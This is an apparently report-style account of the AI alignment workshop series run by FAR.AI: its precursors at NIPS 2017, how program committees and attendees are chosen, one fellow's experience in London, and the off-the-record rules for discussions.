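Alignment researchers had met at NeurIPS before. In December 2017 the conference, then known as NIPS, was in Long Beach, California. In *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and colleagues announced a workshop in the official programme for 9 December. It covered how AI systems can learn what people want, how to make them reliable, and how to cope with users who make mistakes.

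That evening the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, opened a separate meeting in the same city with a dinner. *The Ethics of Value Alignment Workshop* (Perry, 2017) lists the next day's programme of short talks and group discussions about AI in the near term, superintelligence, and whose values an AI should follow. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who helped organise the official workshop, was one of the speakers.

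The separate meeting resembles the later series in its location and use of lightning talks. But it took place after the conference rather than before it, and was meant for a different audience. Perry wanted to bring in philosophers, lawyers and social scientists because the discussion had so far been mainly among technical researchers. Nothing directly connects this meeting with the decision to meet in New Orleans.

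The official workshop has a stronger link with the series, because all five of its organisers later spoke at Alignment Workshops: Jacob Steinhardt in San Francisco; Hadfield-Menell, David Krueger and Anca Dragan in New Orleans; and David Duvenaud in Santa Cruz. They had experience of running a workshop inside NeurIPS, but there is no sign that this influenced where the later workshops took place.

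### How FAR.AI chooses speakers and participants

By 2025 FAR.AI was doing much more than event production. In its job listing *Senior Programs and Strategy Manager*, it sought someone to set each event's goals, plan the agenda, find speakers, set targets for who attended, and run applications and selection. FAR.AI wrote that its events could create new subfields and also fed into its grant-making, so an invitation to speak could matter after the two days were over.

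The manager would share this work with a program committee. FAR.AI named a committee for Santa Cruz in 2024 and for each of the three most recent editions. The San Diego committee was Gleave, Adam Kalai, Roger Grosse of Anthropic and the University of Toronto, Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University, and Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on democratic control of AI. FAR.AI's *London Alignment Workshop* lists Gleave, Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, Daniel Kang of the University of Illinois, and Nicolas Moës of The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit. The Seoul committee had two members, who both worked at Asian universities, and did not include Gleave.

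Committee members have often spoken at earlier workshops. Grosse had spoken in San Francisco and New Orleans, Kasirzadeh in Santa Cruz, and Kang in Santa Cruz and San Diego. Kimin Lee, on the Seoul committee, had also spoken in Santa Cruz. This keeps experienced people involved, but members who know the field through these workshops may keep choosing people they met there. New members from other countries and from policy work probably reduce that risk.

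People who want to attend fill in the *FAR.AI Events Expression of Interest Form*. FAR.AI asks about their job, their research, what they hope to gain, and whether they already work on AI safety. It strongly prefers that they include a link to a Google Scholar profile, which lists a researcher's publications. Every event is by invitation only, and FAR.AI tells applicants not to expect a reply.

Lim, who had worked in physics and industry before joining an AI safety fellowship, reported that about 15% of the fellows who applied to the London workshop were invited. Lim knew of about four who were. If there were no others, about 27 had applied. The fellowship had itself accepted less than 1% of its applicants, so the fellows' success rate is a poor guide to the odds for a professor or a lab researcher. FAR.AI has not published an overall acceptance rate.

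Lim thought the selection process made people more willing to talk, because everyone had passed it and could trust the others to some extent. Lim used an app listing all the participants to arrange three or four private meetings a day. Two people separately recommended the same researcher, who then criticised Lim's project as if reviewing a paper. A chance conversation over coffee led to a possible collaboration. This is what FAR.AI had said it wanted from New Orleans, but Lim, a newcomer who got in and enjoyed it, is not a typical applicant.

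To protect such conversations, FAR.AI also kept everything in London and Seoul off the record unless a participant agreed otherwise or a speaker chose to make a talk public. The rule makes it easier for lab employees to discuss unfinished work or disagree with their employers. It was a change from San Francisco, where the published recordings included the audience's questions and interruptions.

People whom FAR.AI doesn't invite can watch recordings of many of the talks, but they miss the conversations, which Lim found more valuable. A researcher with few publications or no contacts in the field has the most to gain from those conversations and may find it hardest to get an invitation.

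Selecting attendees could also work against the original aim of reaching researchers who were new to alignment. FAR.AI has not explained whether it uses its question about current safety work to find such people or to screen them out. It has at least created another route for some of them, outside the series. It planned to co-host the *Cambridge AI Research Directions (CAIRD) Workshop* in September 2026 to help professors, postdocs and PhD students from Harvard, MIT and other universities find promising research questions in AI safety. That workshop was also by invitation only, but FAR.AI accepted applications.
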